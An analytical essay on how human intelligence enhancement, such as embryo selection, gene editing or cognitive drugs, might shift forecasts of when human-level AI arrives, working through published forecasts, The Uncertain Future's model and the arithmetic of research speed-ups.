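# Human intelligence enhancement in forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

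## What an AI timeline is and what could make researchers smarter

Human intelligence enhancement is any technology that raises people's own cognitive ability, such as embryo selection, gene editing, drugs or brain implants. Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can. People have done most of the research towards it so far, and forecasters usually take for granted that these researchers will stay about as able as they are now. If people become smarter before human-level AI exists, should forecasts of its arrival change, and by how much?

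A few forecasters have included human intelligence enhancement in their estimates, for example in The Uncertain Future, an early online forecasting tool. Most leave it out, and they could be right to, either because human-level AI may arrive before anyone has enhanced a researcher or because AI progress may depend mainly on something other than researchers' intelligence.

### Reading a timeline

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. Forecasters tend to publish only one or two points from it, most often the median, the date by which they think the chance of arrival reaches 50%. Similarly, the 25th percentile is the date by which they think the chance reaches 25%.

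Metaculus, a website that pools probability forecasts from the public, provides an example. In August 2025, its pooled forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was a 25% chance by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, with 1.4% on dates after 2199. The distribution is lopsided, with the lower quartile less than five years before the median and the upper quartile more than nine years after it.

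In a distribution with a long late tail like this one, the most likely year (the mode) usually falls earlier than the median, and people who confuse the two will think a forecast has changed when it hasn't. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists newspapers that made this mistake. The project is a small forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027, the authors' mode. Several newspapers compared that mode with a later figure, the output of the group's new model with every input set to its median, and reported a delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median later, from 2028 to December 2030, but he had never been confident of 2027.

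A third way to describe the same distribution is by its hazard rate, which is the probability that human-level AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance that AI has still not arrived after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the median is the point where this falls to one half. A constant rate of 10% a year puts the median 6.6 years away, and 3% a year puts it nearly 23 years away. The Metaculus quartiles of August 2025 imply an average hazard rate of about 12% a year up to late 2027, about 8% from then until mid-2032 and about 7% for the decade after that. So the forecasters thought human-level AI was unusually likely to arrive in the next few years, and that if it didn't, the problem was probably harder than it had looked.

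Intelligence enhancement is most naturally modeled as a change in the hazard rate. Smarter researchers who start work in 2042 can raise the rate only from that year onwards, and in the distribution above only a quarter of the probability remains by then.

### Human-level and transformative AI

A forecast date means little unless we know what level of AI it refers to. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, while "human-level" describes ability. A system could be one without being the other. Regulation, distrust and a shortage of chips might keep a human-level system from changing much for years. A system that was very bad at half of what people do might still transform the economy because it was so good at the other half.

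Forecasters give artificial general intelligence (AGI, or roughly human-level AI) and transformative AI very different odds. The XPT, a 2022 tournament, put long-range questions to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting political events. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that their median estimate was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, on the Metaculus definition. Yet *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that in a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave transformative AI only a 3.75% chance by 2070, less than a sixth of the probability despite the extra 22 years. Some of the gap may come from asking at a different time and in a different form, and both sets of answers are too old to serve as forecasts today. Still, I would not expect wording alone to produce a gap that size, and a difference between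 one person's "AGI" date and another's "transformative AI" date probably reflects different definitions.

### Three current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters give separate medians for several milestones. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone closest to human-level AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), dated 2 April, gives Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI had moved earlier by about a year and a half since January, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

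The group's latest update, of 16 August 2026, moved the dates slightly earlier again. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's post gives Kokotajlo's new median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as November 2028. This is second-hand, but it fits an interview recorded in late July and published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in which he put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His results from the group's model were 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. In the same update, the group made explicit that all these figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Forecasters who think a slowdown at all likely would therefore give later dates for what will actually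 happen.

Metaculus's forecast falls in the middle. Its question defines a general AI system as a single unified piece of software that meets a list of criteria, which another forecasting site, Manifold, reproduces in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. For example, the software must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine and can send it images and audio as well as text. The median has hardly moved in a year. It was July 2032 in August 2025 and September 2032 in a copy that the Longterm Wiki took in March 2026, and another commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post reported February 2033 on 4 September. 80,000 Hours points out that the definition is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, but also too loose because it leaves out long projects and new scientific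 ideas. A system could therefore satisfy it and still be of little help in research. The people who choose to forecast on Metaculus also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives a much later date. The institute asked a standing panel of experts for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. The median year was 2050. Experts may not agree that AGI exists until some time after it arrives, perhaps years, which would make this date later than the arrival of AGI itself. But the 2050 figure also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, which makes it earlier than an unconditional median would be. For example, someone who gives agreement this century an 80% chance, with a median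 of 2050 if it happens, thinks there is only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, and reaches 50% at some later date.

The forecasts differ by more than twenty years, and not only because their definitions differ. Individual forecasters have also changed their estimates a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's own reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, around 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by the start of 2026. An adjustment of a few months for smarter researchers would be tiny compared with these changes. More basically, the choice of forecast determines how much time enhancement has to make a difference, from almost none if human-level AI is expected in 2029 to a generation if it is expected in 2050 or later.

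### What an IQ score measures

Most estimates of enhancement state the gain in IQ points. An IQ test is a set of tasks in reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, so a single score is informative. Psychologists scale the results so that the average in a reference population of the same age is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. On a bell curve, about 68% of people score within one standard deviation of the average, here between 85 and 115. About 2.3% score above 130, and roughly one person in 740 scores above 145.

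Small shifts in the average therefore have large effects at the top. If a whole population gained 15 IQ points, the share scoring above 145 on the old norms would rise from 0.13% to 2.3%, about seventeen times as many people. This is the main reason to take seriously the idea that a modest, widely used enhancement could matter for science.

IQ scores rank people rather than measure amounts of ability. Someone with an IQ of 150 does not have one and a half times the ability of someone at 100, and the scale doesn't determine how much more research 15 extra points would produce. Scores above about 160 are unreliable because too few people score that high to calibrate a test. The tests also don't measure knowledge of a field, persistence, originality or the ability to pick a problem worth solving. Scores do predict performance at school and at work moderately well, which makes IQ a reasonable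 measure of a gain in ability, but estimating how much research that gain would produce is a separate problem.

### Whom the technologies would change

For a forecast, the most important feature of an enhancement technology is the age of the people it affects. Embryo selection and gene editing affect future children, who must grow up before they can become researchers. In embryo selection, parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose among their embryos with the help of a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. In gene editing, scientists would alter the variants themselves. Research careers begin at about age 25, so someone born in 2027 would start one in about 2052, which is later than all the medians above.

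Drugs, brain stimulation and implants would act on working adults, so they could in principle affect research within a few years of being shown to work. A forecaster who expects human-level AI soon can almost entirely ignore enhancement of embryos, but cannot dismiss an effective drug on timing alone. The doubt about drugs is whether an effective one will be developed.

AI tools such as coding assistants also increase what a researcher gets done, but they do part of the work rather than improve the person's own ability. AI uplift is the factor by which these tools speed up their users, and some forecasters already model it in detail. Changing the estimate of uplift can shift a forecast considerably. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in significant part because the forecasters now expected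 less speed-up from AI before that point. Forecasters who add human enhancement to such a model have to keep it separate from AI uplift to avoid counting the same acceleration twice. The right starting point is a baseline forecast, meaning the AI timeline that holds if no new enhancement technology speeds up research, and it should already include the effect of AI tools.

### The five links in any estimate

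To get from a technology to a change in the baseline forecast, a forecaster needs five quantities:

1. The enhancement date, *T*: the number of years from now until enhanced people are doing AI research in numbers that matter. The first successful trial, or the first birth, comes well before this.
2. The gain in ability, in IQ points or standard deviations against a fixed reference population. It has to be the gain for the sort of person who does AI research, who probably starts far above 100.
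3. The share of AI researchers who are enhanced, ideally weighted by how much each of them contributes.
4. The productivity multiplier, *k*: the research output of an enhanced researcher divided by what the same person would have produced unenhanced. A comparison of clever researchers with less clever ones is only a rough guide to it, since the two groups also differ in training, health and luck.
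5. The speed-up factor, *m*: the pace of AI progress with enhancement divided by its pace in the baseline forecast.

To a first approximation, the third and fourth links combine into one formula. If a share *s* of otherwise similar researchers each become *k* times as productive, total research output rises by a factor of 1 + *s*(*k* − 1). If one researcher in ten takes a treatment that doubles their output, the total rises by 10%. If one in a hundred takes it, the total rises by 1%, and even a fivefold increase in their productivity would add only 4%. The fifth link may shrink the effect further, because progress in AI also depends on computing power, which does not grow just because researchers become cleverer. Enhancement could even slow AI progress, if abler people chose to go more slowly.

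Any one of the five factors can limit the whole estimate, so a forecaster who is sure that one of them is weak can sometimes skip the rest. For example, if *T* is thirty years and the baseline median is 2030, the other four hardly matter.

Splitting a question into parts like this risks producing an answer far from the one forecasters would give directly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* took superforecasters' answers on separate inputs and ran them through a model built by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with the 3.75% that superforecasters gave when asked outright. One of those numbers must be badly wrong, but the exercise doesn't show which. A forecaster who fills in the five links should expect a similar mismatch, and should check whether they believe the resulting date before using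 it to change a forecast.

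## Forecasts that have included human enhancement

The Uncertain Future, a web application, is the most detailed attempt to include human enhancement in an AI timeline, and one of the oldest. It was made by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Users entered their beliefs about various technologies and risks, and the application calculated the AI timeline those beliefs implied. Seven people developed most of it in the summer of 2008, according to *Uncertain Future*, the institute's notes accompanying the code. The institute announced the release in December 2009.

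The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* splits the question "When will human-level AI be invented?" into four parts. Users first said whether such AI was possible in principle. They then estimated how long it would take under business as usual, meaning without catastrophes or "brain-boosting methods that seriously speed up research". They adjusted this baseline forecast for catastrophes in the third part and for brain-boosting methods in the fourth.

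The developers used "human-level AI" to mean a system that can pursue complex goals, plan, create and learn from experience about as competently as a person. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that such a system need not match people in every domain, be conscious or have a sense of humour.

### How the application built a baseline

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes the model as a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net connects uncertain quantities with arrows, and the probabilities for each quantity depend only on the quantities whose arrows point to it. In the continuous-time version, a quantity can change state at any moment, for example from "not enough computing power" to "enough". The developers fixed the arrows, so users could change the numbers but not the structure. For instance, users could not add the possibility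 that enhanced scientists would also improve enhancement itself.

The baseline contained two routes to AI. The first, which the developers called neuromorphic AI, was a software copy of the human brain detailed enough to reproduce its intelligence. *A5 Math* calculates the chance of having it in a given year by multiplying the probabilities that AI is possible in principle, that the best-funded project can afford enough hardware by then, and that neuroscientists know enough about the brain by then. Answers of 90%, 50% and 20% for 2030 give a 9% chance. The second route was AI designed from a theory of intelligence, for which users entered a distribution of dates directly.

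Most answers took the form of a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For dates, the developers counted the years from 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. Users set a central value and a spread, which gave a single peak and a long tail toward later dates. The developers chose this shape partly because multiplying many independent factors tends to produce it, and they thought uncertainty about technology usually came from several such factors.

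### The five questions about enhancement

The introduction to *Question 9* lists brain-training games, drugs and brain-computer interfaces as possible ways to raise intelligence, but four of its five sub-questions concern only embryo selection, particularly iterated embryo selection. In this technique, scientists would grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, fertilise the eggs, read the embryos' genes, and use the best embryos to produce the next round of eggs and sperm. They could complete several generations of selection in the laboratory without waiting for anyone to grow up. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing the technique in its current form. Shulman published that description as a page of The Uncertain Future, *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?* (2009).

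The developers listed claims from experts and commentators beside each question. Most had a button that loaded a distribution based on the developers' own interpretation of the claim. The table gives the lowest and highest medians of these distributions, converted from the logarithms in the code.

| What users estimated | Lowest suggested median | Highest suggested median |
|---|---|---|
| Year when sequencing a human genome costs under $1,000 | 2010 | 2014 |
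| Year when laboratories can reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells | 2015 | 2020 |
| Output of a selected scientist relative to an average one, 50 years after the $1,000 genome | 1.3 | 100 |
| Selected children conceived per year who will become scientists, 50 years after adoption begins | 10 | about 160,000 |
| Multiplier on all research from every other kind of enhancement, by 2070 | 1.3 | 7 |

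The suggestions nearly agree on the two dates, but differ enormously on how productive selected scientists would be and how many there would be. The highest values also have little evidence behind them. The developers based the hundredfold gain in output on their reading of a 2006 study by David Lubinski and colleagues, who followed children with ability scores in the top 0.01%. By their mid-thirties, these people had done about as well as students from leading American graduate programmes, which doesn't suggest that any of them did a hundred times as much research as the average scientist. The sevenfold multiplier in the last row is based partly on a poll in which a fifth of scientists reported taking drugs to improve their performance, which is evidence that scientists want such drugs but not that the drugs work.

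### How the answers moved the date

The developers treated enhancement as a change in the rate of scientific progress. *A9 Math* measures this progress in "science years", where one science year is the work 100,000 unenhanced researchers do in a calendar year. If AI would have arrived in 2060 without enhancement, but smarter scientists fit ten extra science years into the period before 2050, then AI arrives in 2050 instead.

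The number of science years in calendar year *t*, which is the speed-up factor *m* for that year, was

*m*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) × (100,000 + *S*(*t*)) / 100,000.

*S*(*t*) is the number of embryo-selected researchers conceived at least 20 years earlier, each weighted by how many ordinary scientists they could replace. *A*(*t*) is the multiplier from all other enhancement. It started at 1 in 2010 and grew at a constant percentage rate to the level the user entered for 2070, the model's final year. The application calculated this for the whole range of a user's answers, so it produced a distribution of speed-ups.

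The suggested answers can be used to estimate roughly how much this changed a forecast. One set of inputs is 2014 for the $1,000 genome, 2018 for artificial eggs and sperm, the high figure for adoption, and a doubling of output, which is how the developers interpreted the evidence on the heritability of IQ. With these inputs, the first selected scientists start work in 2038 and make research 0.6% faster in 2050, 5% faster in 2060 and 43% faster in 2070. This adds a little over two years of progress by the end of 2070, nearly all of it in the final decade. Replacing the doubling with the hundredfold gain adds about 22 years by 2070, but still only about one by 2060. These figures use only medians, and the long upper tails of the full distributions would make the average gain larger.

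The single question about everything else has a much larger effect. Its lowest suggested answer, a multiplier of about 1.3 by 2070, adds seven and a half years of progress by then, more than three times the gain from embryo selection with doubled output. The highest adds about 21 years by 2040 and more than 120 by 2070. The effect is larger because the model applied the multiplier to every researcher and increased it from 2010 onward, rather than only after children had grown up.

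That question covered much more than human ability. It listed augmented reality alongside smart drugs and implants, and one suggested answer, with a median of about 4.5, was based entirely on better software and better ways for researchers to organise their work. Much of the acceleration users got from this question was therefore closer to AI uplift than to enhancement.

The base of 100,000 researchers is also a problem, because the adoption question was about research scientists in general, and 100,000 might be a fair figure for people who do research relevant to AI. The developers told users that about 135 million children are born each year and that five in a thousand become researchers, which makes 675,000 future researchers a year. (They printed "roughly 7 million", which is about ten times too high.) If 675,000 people a year enter research and stay for 40 years, the world has 27 million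 researchers. In the reconstruction above, the selected scientists of 2070 do the work of about 43,000 ordinary ones, which is 43% of the application's base but less than 0.2% of 27 million. The 43% figure is right only if practically all of the selected scientists go into AI.

Other assumptions also affect the answer, some more than others. The developers assumed that no researcher retires before 2070, which makes little difference for people who start work in 2038. They assumed that selected scientists add to the workforce rather than replace others, which makes the effect larger. They also assumed that a million researchers achieve as much in one year as a thousand researchers do in a thousand years, which is hard to believe of any field where results depend on earlier ones. The developers explain in the help page for The Uncertain Future's final answer that the speed-up applied to the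 entire baseline, so it brought forward cheaper hardware as well as better ideas. In effect, they assumed that the last of the five links, from research output to AI progress, was at full strength.

In the FAQ for The Uncertain Future, the developers point out another weakness. The application treated a user's uncertainties as independent, but technology in general might move faster or slower than the user thinks, which would shift many answers together. If AI and biotechnology both progress quickly, AI arrives before the first selected children have grown up, and if both progress slowly, there are few selected scientists even by 2070. Enhancement changes the forecast most when biotechnology is fast and AI is slow, and a model with independent answers gives that combination too much weight.

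### What is left of it

Nobody seems to have published users' answers, so we can't tell how far the enhancement questions moved a typical forecast. Rayhawk and colleagues presented their paper five months before the release announcement and reported no timelines in it. Their only remark about results is that, for many users, the storyline they thought most likely turned out to have less than half of their total probability. The developers warned users that they would probably adjust too little from the default answers, but didn't list the defaults in the FAQ or the mathematical notes.

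The institute released the application's code under a free licence (*The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source*, 2011). The application ran as a Java applet, which browsers later stopped supporting, but *Instructions for running The Uncertain Future* (riceissa, 2020) explains how to start it without a browser. The surviving code has at least one fault relevant to enhancement. The buttons for the fifth sub-question write the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles into the same box, so anyone who relied on them probably got a garbled distribution for the most influential of the five answers.

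The Uncertain Future is now of little value as a forecast, but its structure is still useful. Users have to specify a date, a gain, a number of people and a multiplier, so anyone who disagrees with the result can find out which of these estimates is responsible.

### Enhancement as a route of its own

Most other writers who mention enhancement have treated it as an alternative to AI. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, did so in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that popularised the idea that technology would soon produce greater-than-human intelligence. He named four ways this might happen: computers might become intelligent, large computer networks might become intelligent, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. He called work on the human side "intelligence amplification"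 and suspected it was an easier route than AI alone. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, but gave no separate range for each route.

Human enhancement could provide another route to smarter-than-human intelligence or speed up AI research, and these affect a forecast differently. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of surpassing today's humans by some date, and enhanced people independently have a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them does so is 55%, but the chance of human-level AI is still 50%. Enhancement raises that chance only if enhanced people arrive early enough to work on AI, and Vinge's range does not include an estimate of that.

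Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closer to connecting enhancement with AI timelines. Bostrom counts biological enhancement as one path to superintelligence, along with AI, brain emulation, brain-computer interfaces and better-organised groups of people. He thinks it could produce weak forms of superintelligence, while machines could go much further. He also argues that enhanced people might be able to build machine intelligence even if unenhanced people couldn't, and that anyone who thinks about the second half of this century has to allow for a generation of genetically enhanced scientists. This argument raises the chance of AI arriving in any given year after about 2050, if it hasn't arrived already, but doesn't change the chance for earlier years. Bostrom doesn't estimate the size of the increase.

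*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, lists obstacles to AI, such as the end of Moore's law, and factors that could make it arrive sooner, such as more hardware and larger datasets. One of these factors is "accelerated science", where the chapter mentions that drugs and brain-computer interfaces might make scientists more effective. This takes up part of a sentence that also mentions the growing number of scientists in China and India, and the chapter doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The Uncertain Future, which Salamon had helped develop three years earlier, included five questions about enhancement.

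The nearest thing to a successor is *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a list of events that might happen before advanced AGI and would matter if they did. Kokotajlo wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, before he led the AI Futures Project. He used letters to mark what each event might affect, including how long AI takes to develop. Readers could enter the probability that each event would occur in a strategically relevant way before advanced AGI, then press a button to generate a random future.

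Three of Kokotajlo's entries concern enhancement. He wrote that existing "study drugs" such as modafinil did not seem to have sped up progress substantially in any field, but that new drugs might be more effective. Medicine that prolonged the years of peak mental ability could, he wrote, have a similar effect. He thought genetic changes could accelerate research, especially research that depends more on "genius" than on money or experience. He also expected strong brain-machine interfaces to accelerate research, including research on AI.

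Kokotajlo's remark about study drugs is also a small test of The Uncertain Future, whose highest suggested path for non-genetic enhancement would have made research 39% faster in 2020 than in 2010. He could see no substantial effect from the drugs, which were only part of that multiplier but were the main evidence offered for it.

Kokotajlo also supplied probabilities that readers can load into the boxes with a click, but that do not appear in the article's text. They are poor evidence, because he spent a few seconds on each, called them "non-expert, hasty guesses" and asked readers not to take them seriously. The button did not account for correlations between events or calculate a date for AI. If a reader gave effective drugs a 30% chance, the drugs would appear in about three futures out of ten, with no indication of how much sooner AI would then arrive.

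### Forecasts that leave it out

The second part of The Uncertain Future explicitly excludes enhancement, so its forecast is a clear baseline to which a correction for enhancement can be added. Most forecasts never mention enhancement, so it is much harder to know how much of its effect they already include.

The large surveys of AI researchers allowed respondents to take human enhancement into account but didn't require it. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, who have run several of these surveys, told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had set the same condition in an earlier survey. It rules out a nuclear war but not an effective enhancement drug, so a respondent who expected smarter scientists by 2060 could have given an earlier date for that reason. Probably very few did, but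 the published answers don't separate them from the rest.

Formal models are easier to check because their inputs are explicit. Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors (2020), for years one of the most influential forecasts of transformative AI, starts from estimates of how much computation it would take to train such a system, based partly on comparisons with the human brain. She then projects how fast algorithms will reduce that requirement, how fast computing will get cheaper and how much money developers will spend. The model has no input for researchers' ability. The natural way to include smarter researchers would be to change the rate at which algorithms improve, which Cotra projected mainly from past trends.

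More recent work also leaves out human enhancement. GATE, a model that Epoch released in 2025, tracks investment, computing power and the automation of tasks, but has no variable for enhanced people. The AI Futures Project's model includes human researchers and the quality of their judgement, mainly as a baseline for how much AI can add, but the researchers don't become more capable over time. Kokotajlo must be aware of the possibility, but the project states its assumption about government slowdowns and says nothing about enhancement.

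A forecast with dates as early as his can reasonably leave out enhancement, since hardly anything but a remarkable drug could matter in time. Early AI would also make the work of people who favour enhancement pointless, so they have to argue about AI timelines. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a defence of genetic enhancement, rejects the premise of its title. Its author has heard no convincing case that AI researchers have already found what would produce a smarter-than-human general intelligence. Readers who accept that also have reason to include enhancement in their own forecasts.

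Models that project past trends may include some enhancement without mentioning it. If researchers became somewhat more able over the period of the data, for instance through better schooling, the trend already reflects this, and extending it assumes that such gains continue. A correction should therefore include only enhancement beyond that pace. It is harder to tell what is already included in forecasts that people make by overall judgement, such as those on Metaculus. The forecasters may have considered enhancement and dismissed it, allowed a year for it, or never thought of it. Subtracting a year for enhancement would be right only if they had never thought of it.

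## How a research speed-up moves the forecast date

Adjusting a baseline forecast for enhancement takes only two numbers, the enhancement date *T* and the speed-up factor *m*. Both are hard to estimate, since *T* depends on the technology and *m* on how much researchers' ability affects AI progress. But the arithmetic is simple, and rough estimates are sometimes enough to rule out a large effect.

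### The shifting rule

Suppose that in the baseline forecast human-level AI would arrive *X* years from now, and that enhanced researchers make AI progress *m* times faster from year *T* onward. If *X* is no later than *T*, AI arrives before they have done any work, and the date stays at *X*. If *X* is later than *T*, then *X* − *T* years of work remain when they start. At the faster pace this work takes (*X* − *T*)/*m* years, so AI arrives in year

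*T* + (*X* − *T*)/*m*.

For example, if human-level AI would take 40 years without a speed-up, and research runs 1.5 times faster from year 25, the last 15 years of work take 10 years and AI arrives in year 35.

The time saved is (*X* − *T*)(1 − 1/*m*). Research that goes 10% faster saves one eleventh of the remaining time, research that goes 50% faster saves a third, and doubling the pace saves half. No speed-up can save more than the remaining time, *X* − *T*.

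A forecast contains many possible values of *X*, and the rule applies to each of them without changing their order. A forecaster can therefore find the new median, 90th percentile or any other percentile by putting the old one into the formula. Finding the new mean requires applying the formula to every scenario and averaging the results.

The mode, or most likely year, doesn't follow the rule. With a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the most likely year for AI to arrive is year 1, at 5%. If the pace of research doubles after year 10, the chance of arrival in year 11 becomes 5.8%, higher than in any other year. The mode moves ten years later, even though the speed-up doesn't delay AI in any scenario.

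### A worked example

A constant hazard rate of 5% a year gives a median arrival time of 13.5 years and a 90th percentile of 44.9. The table compares this baseline with a large, late speed-up and a small, early one. All figures are in years from now.

| | Baseline | 1.5 times faster from year 25 | 1.2 times faster from year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Median | 13.5 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
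| 75th percentile | 27.0 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| 90th percentile | 44.9 | 38.3 | 39.1 |
| Mean | 19.5 | 17.7 | 17.6 |

The late speed-up doesn't change the median, but it brings the 90th percentile forward by more than six years and the mean by about 1.8 years. The early one moves the median by about seven months and has almost the same effect on the mean, so the means barely distinguish the two. Someone who reported only medians would conclude that the late speed-up, which is the larger one, has no effect.

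Engineers use the same rule to test products that take too long to wear out. They run a device under normal conditions, then raise the temperature or voltage to make it fail sooner. Dutta, Sultana and Kayal (2021), in *Statistical inference for Gumbel Type-II distribution under simple step-stress life test*, describe a model in which the higher stress multiplies the device's remaining life by a constant. For a research speed-up, that constant would be 1/*m*. In another model, which *Robust inference for an interval-monitored step-stress experiment under proportional hazards* (2024) credits to Bhattacharyya and Soejoeti, the higher stress multiplies the hazard rate instead. Dutta and colleagues note that the two models agree if the original hazard rate is constant.

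The choice of model matters when the hazard rate falls over time, as it usually does in AI forecasts. For example, if the hazard rate is 5% a year for 20 years and 1% after that, the baseline chance of AI by year 20 is 64%. If research runs twice as fast from year 10, the shifting rule raises that chance to 68%, because researchers reach the 1% period after 15 years instead of 20. Doubling the hazard rate from year 10 raises it to 79%.

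The shifting rule is right if the hazard rate falls because the remaining problems are harder, since faster researchers get to the hard problems sooner. It is also right if the forecaster is unsure how hard AI is, because the rule then holds in each possible world. It works less well if the hazard rate falls for reasons tied to the calendar, such as slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers in later years, because cleverer researchers wouldn't bring that slowdown forward. A reply to a reader under one of the AI Futures Project's posts gives this slower growth as part of the reason for the long tail of the group's forecast.

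### A speed-up that builds gradually

Enhanced people would not all start work on the same day. The first few would be junior, and their numbers would grow over decades. To allow for this, let *m*(*t*) be the pace of progress in year *t*, relative to the baseline. The progress made by year *t* is the area under *m* from now until then, and AI arrives when that area reaches *X*:

∫₀ᵗ *m*(*u*) d*u* = *X*.

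If *m* is 1 until year *T* and constant afterwards, this reduces to the simple rule. The Uncertain Future's "science years" were the same sum, calculated in one-year steps.

If the pace in the worked example climbs steadily from 1 in year 25 to 1.5 in year 45, instead of jumping, the 90th percentile is 41.5 years rather than 38.3. The gradual start therefore moves the forecast only about half as far. A forecaster who keeps the simple rule should set *T* well after the first enhanced researcher starts work.

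Forecasters already use this method to account for AI speeding up research. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people would need to get from one AI milestone to the next without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up research at each milestone. A simulation then calculates how long the work would take with AI's help, as the speed-up rises from its value at one milestone to its value at the next.

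### A short forecast and a long one

The AI Futures Project, whose dates were already among the earliest, moved them much earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the group's closest equivalent to human-level AI, will arrive before 2028. Their main reason for moving the dates was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

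Human enhancement can barely move the median of such a forecast. A forecaster at the cautious end might have a median of the end of 2028 for human-level AI. If a new drug made research 20% faster from January 2028, that median would move two months earlier. Nobody has such a drug, and a company would need to get it to most of its researchers in little more than a year. The median for the forecaster at 65% falls before 2028, so it wouldn't move at all.

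The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel leaves much more time. Its median date is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, but these dates are conditional on agreement before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the unconditional chances are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the unconditional median is 2057 or 2058. The table shows how many years earlier each date becomes in three illustrative cases. The year 2055 is roughly when selected or edited children born in the next few years could be doing research in significant numbers.

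| Speed-up | 20% date (2039) | 40% date (2050) | Median (2057–58) | 60% date (2065) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster from 2036 (enhanced adults) | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 20% faster from 2055 (enhanced children) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 50% faster from 2055 (enhanced children) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

The speed-up would also raise the 80%. If research runs 20% faster from 2055, progress that would have taken until 2109 is complete by 2100, so AGI arrives this century in some scenarios where it would otherwise have arrived in the next.

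The two forecasts have drawn opposite criticisms. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to argue that real research tasks are messier than benchmarks and that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are too aggressive. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that experts had expected too little and superforecasters even less. If that pattern continues, the panel's dates are too late and the table overstates what enhancement can do. The AI Futures Project's dates are too early if the essay is right, and enhancement may then have more time than that group's median suggests.

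### The argument from long tails

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI alignment before turning to genetic enhancement, accepts that children born today would be too late if AI arrives within 15 years. In the *FAQ*, he argues that enhancement is still worth pursuing because AI could take much longer. He is concerned with existential risk from AI, and considers the benefit if enhanced people made AI safe in 40 years rather than 50. That benefit is the probability that AI arrives between those dates. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, this is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. At 10% a year, which he calls an extremely aggressive timeline, it is still about 1%.

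The arithmetic is correct, and a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction would be enormously valuable. But with the same figures, doubling the hazard rate cuts the tail probability to less than a fifth of its previous value. The effect of a research speed-up on the forecast shrinks even more. In the worked example, speeding up research by a factor of 1.5 from year 25 brought the mean arrival date forward by 1.8 years. At a hazard rate of 10%, the shift is less than three months, because there is only a 7% chance that AI has not arrived by year 25, and the expected wait after that is shorter too.

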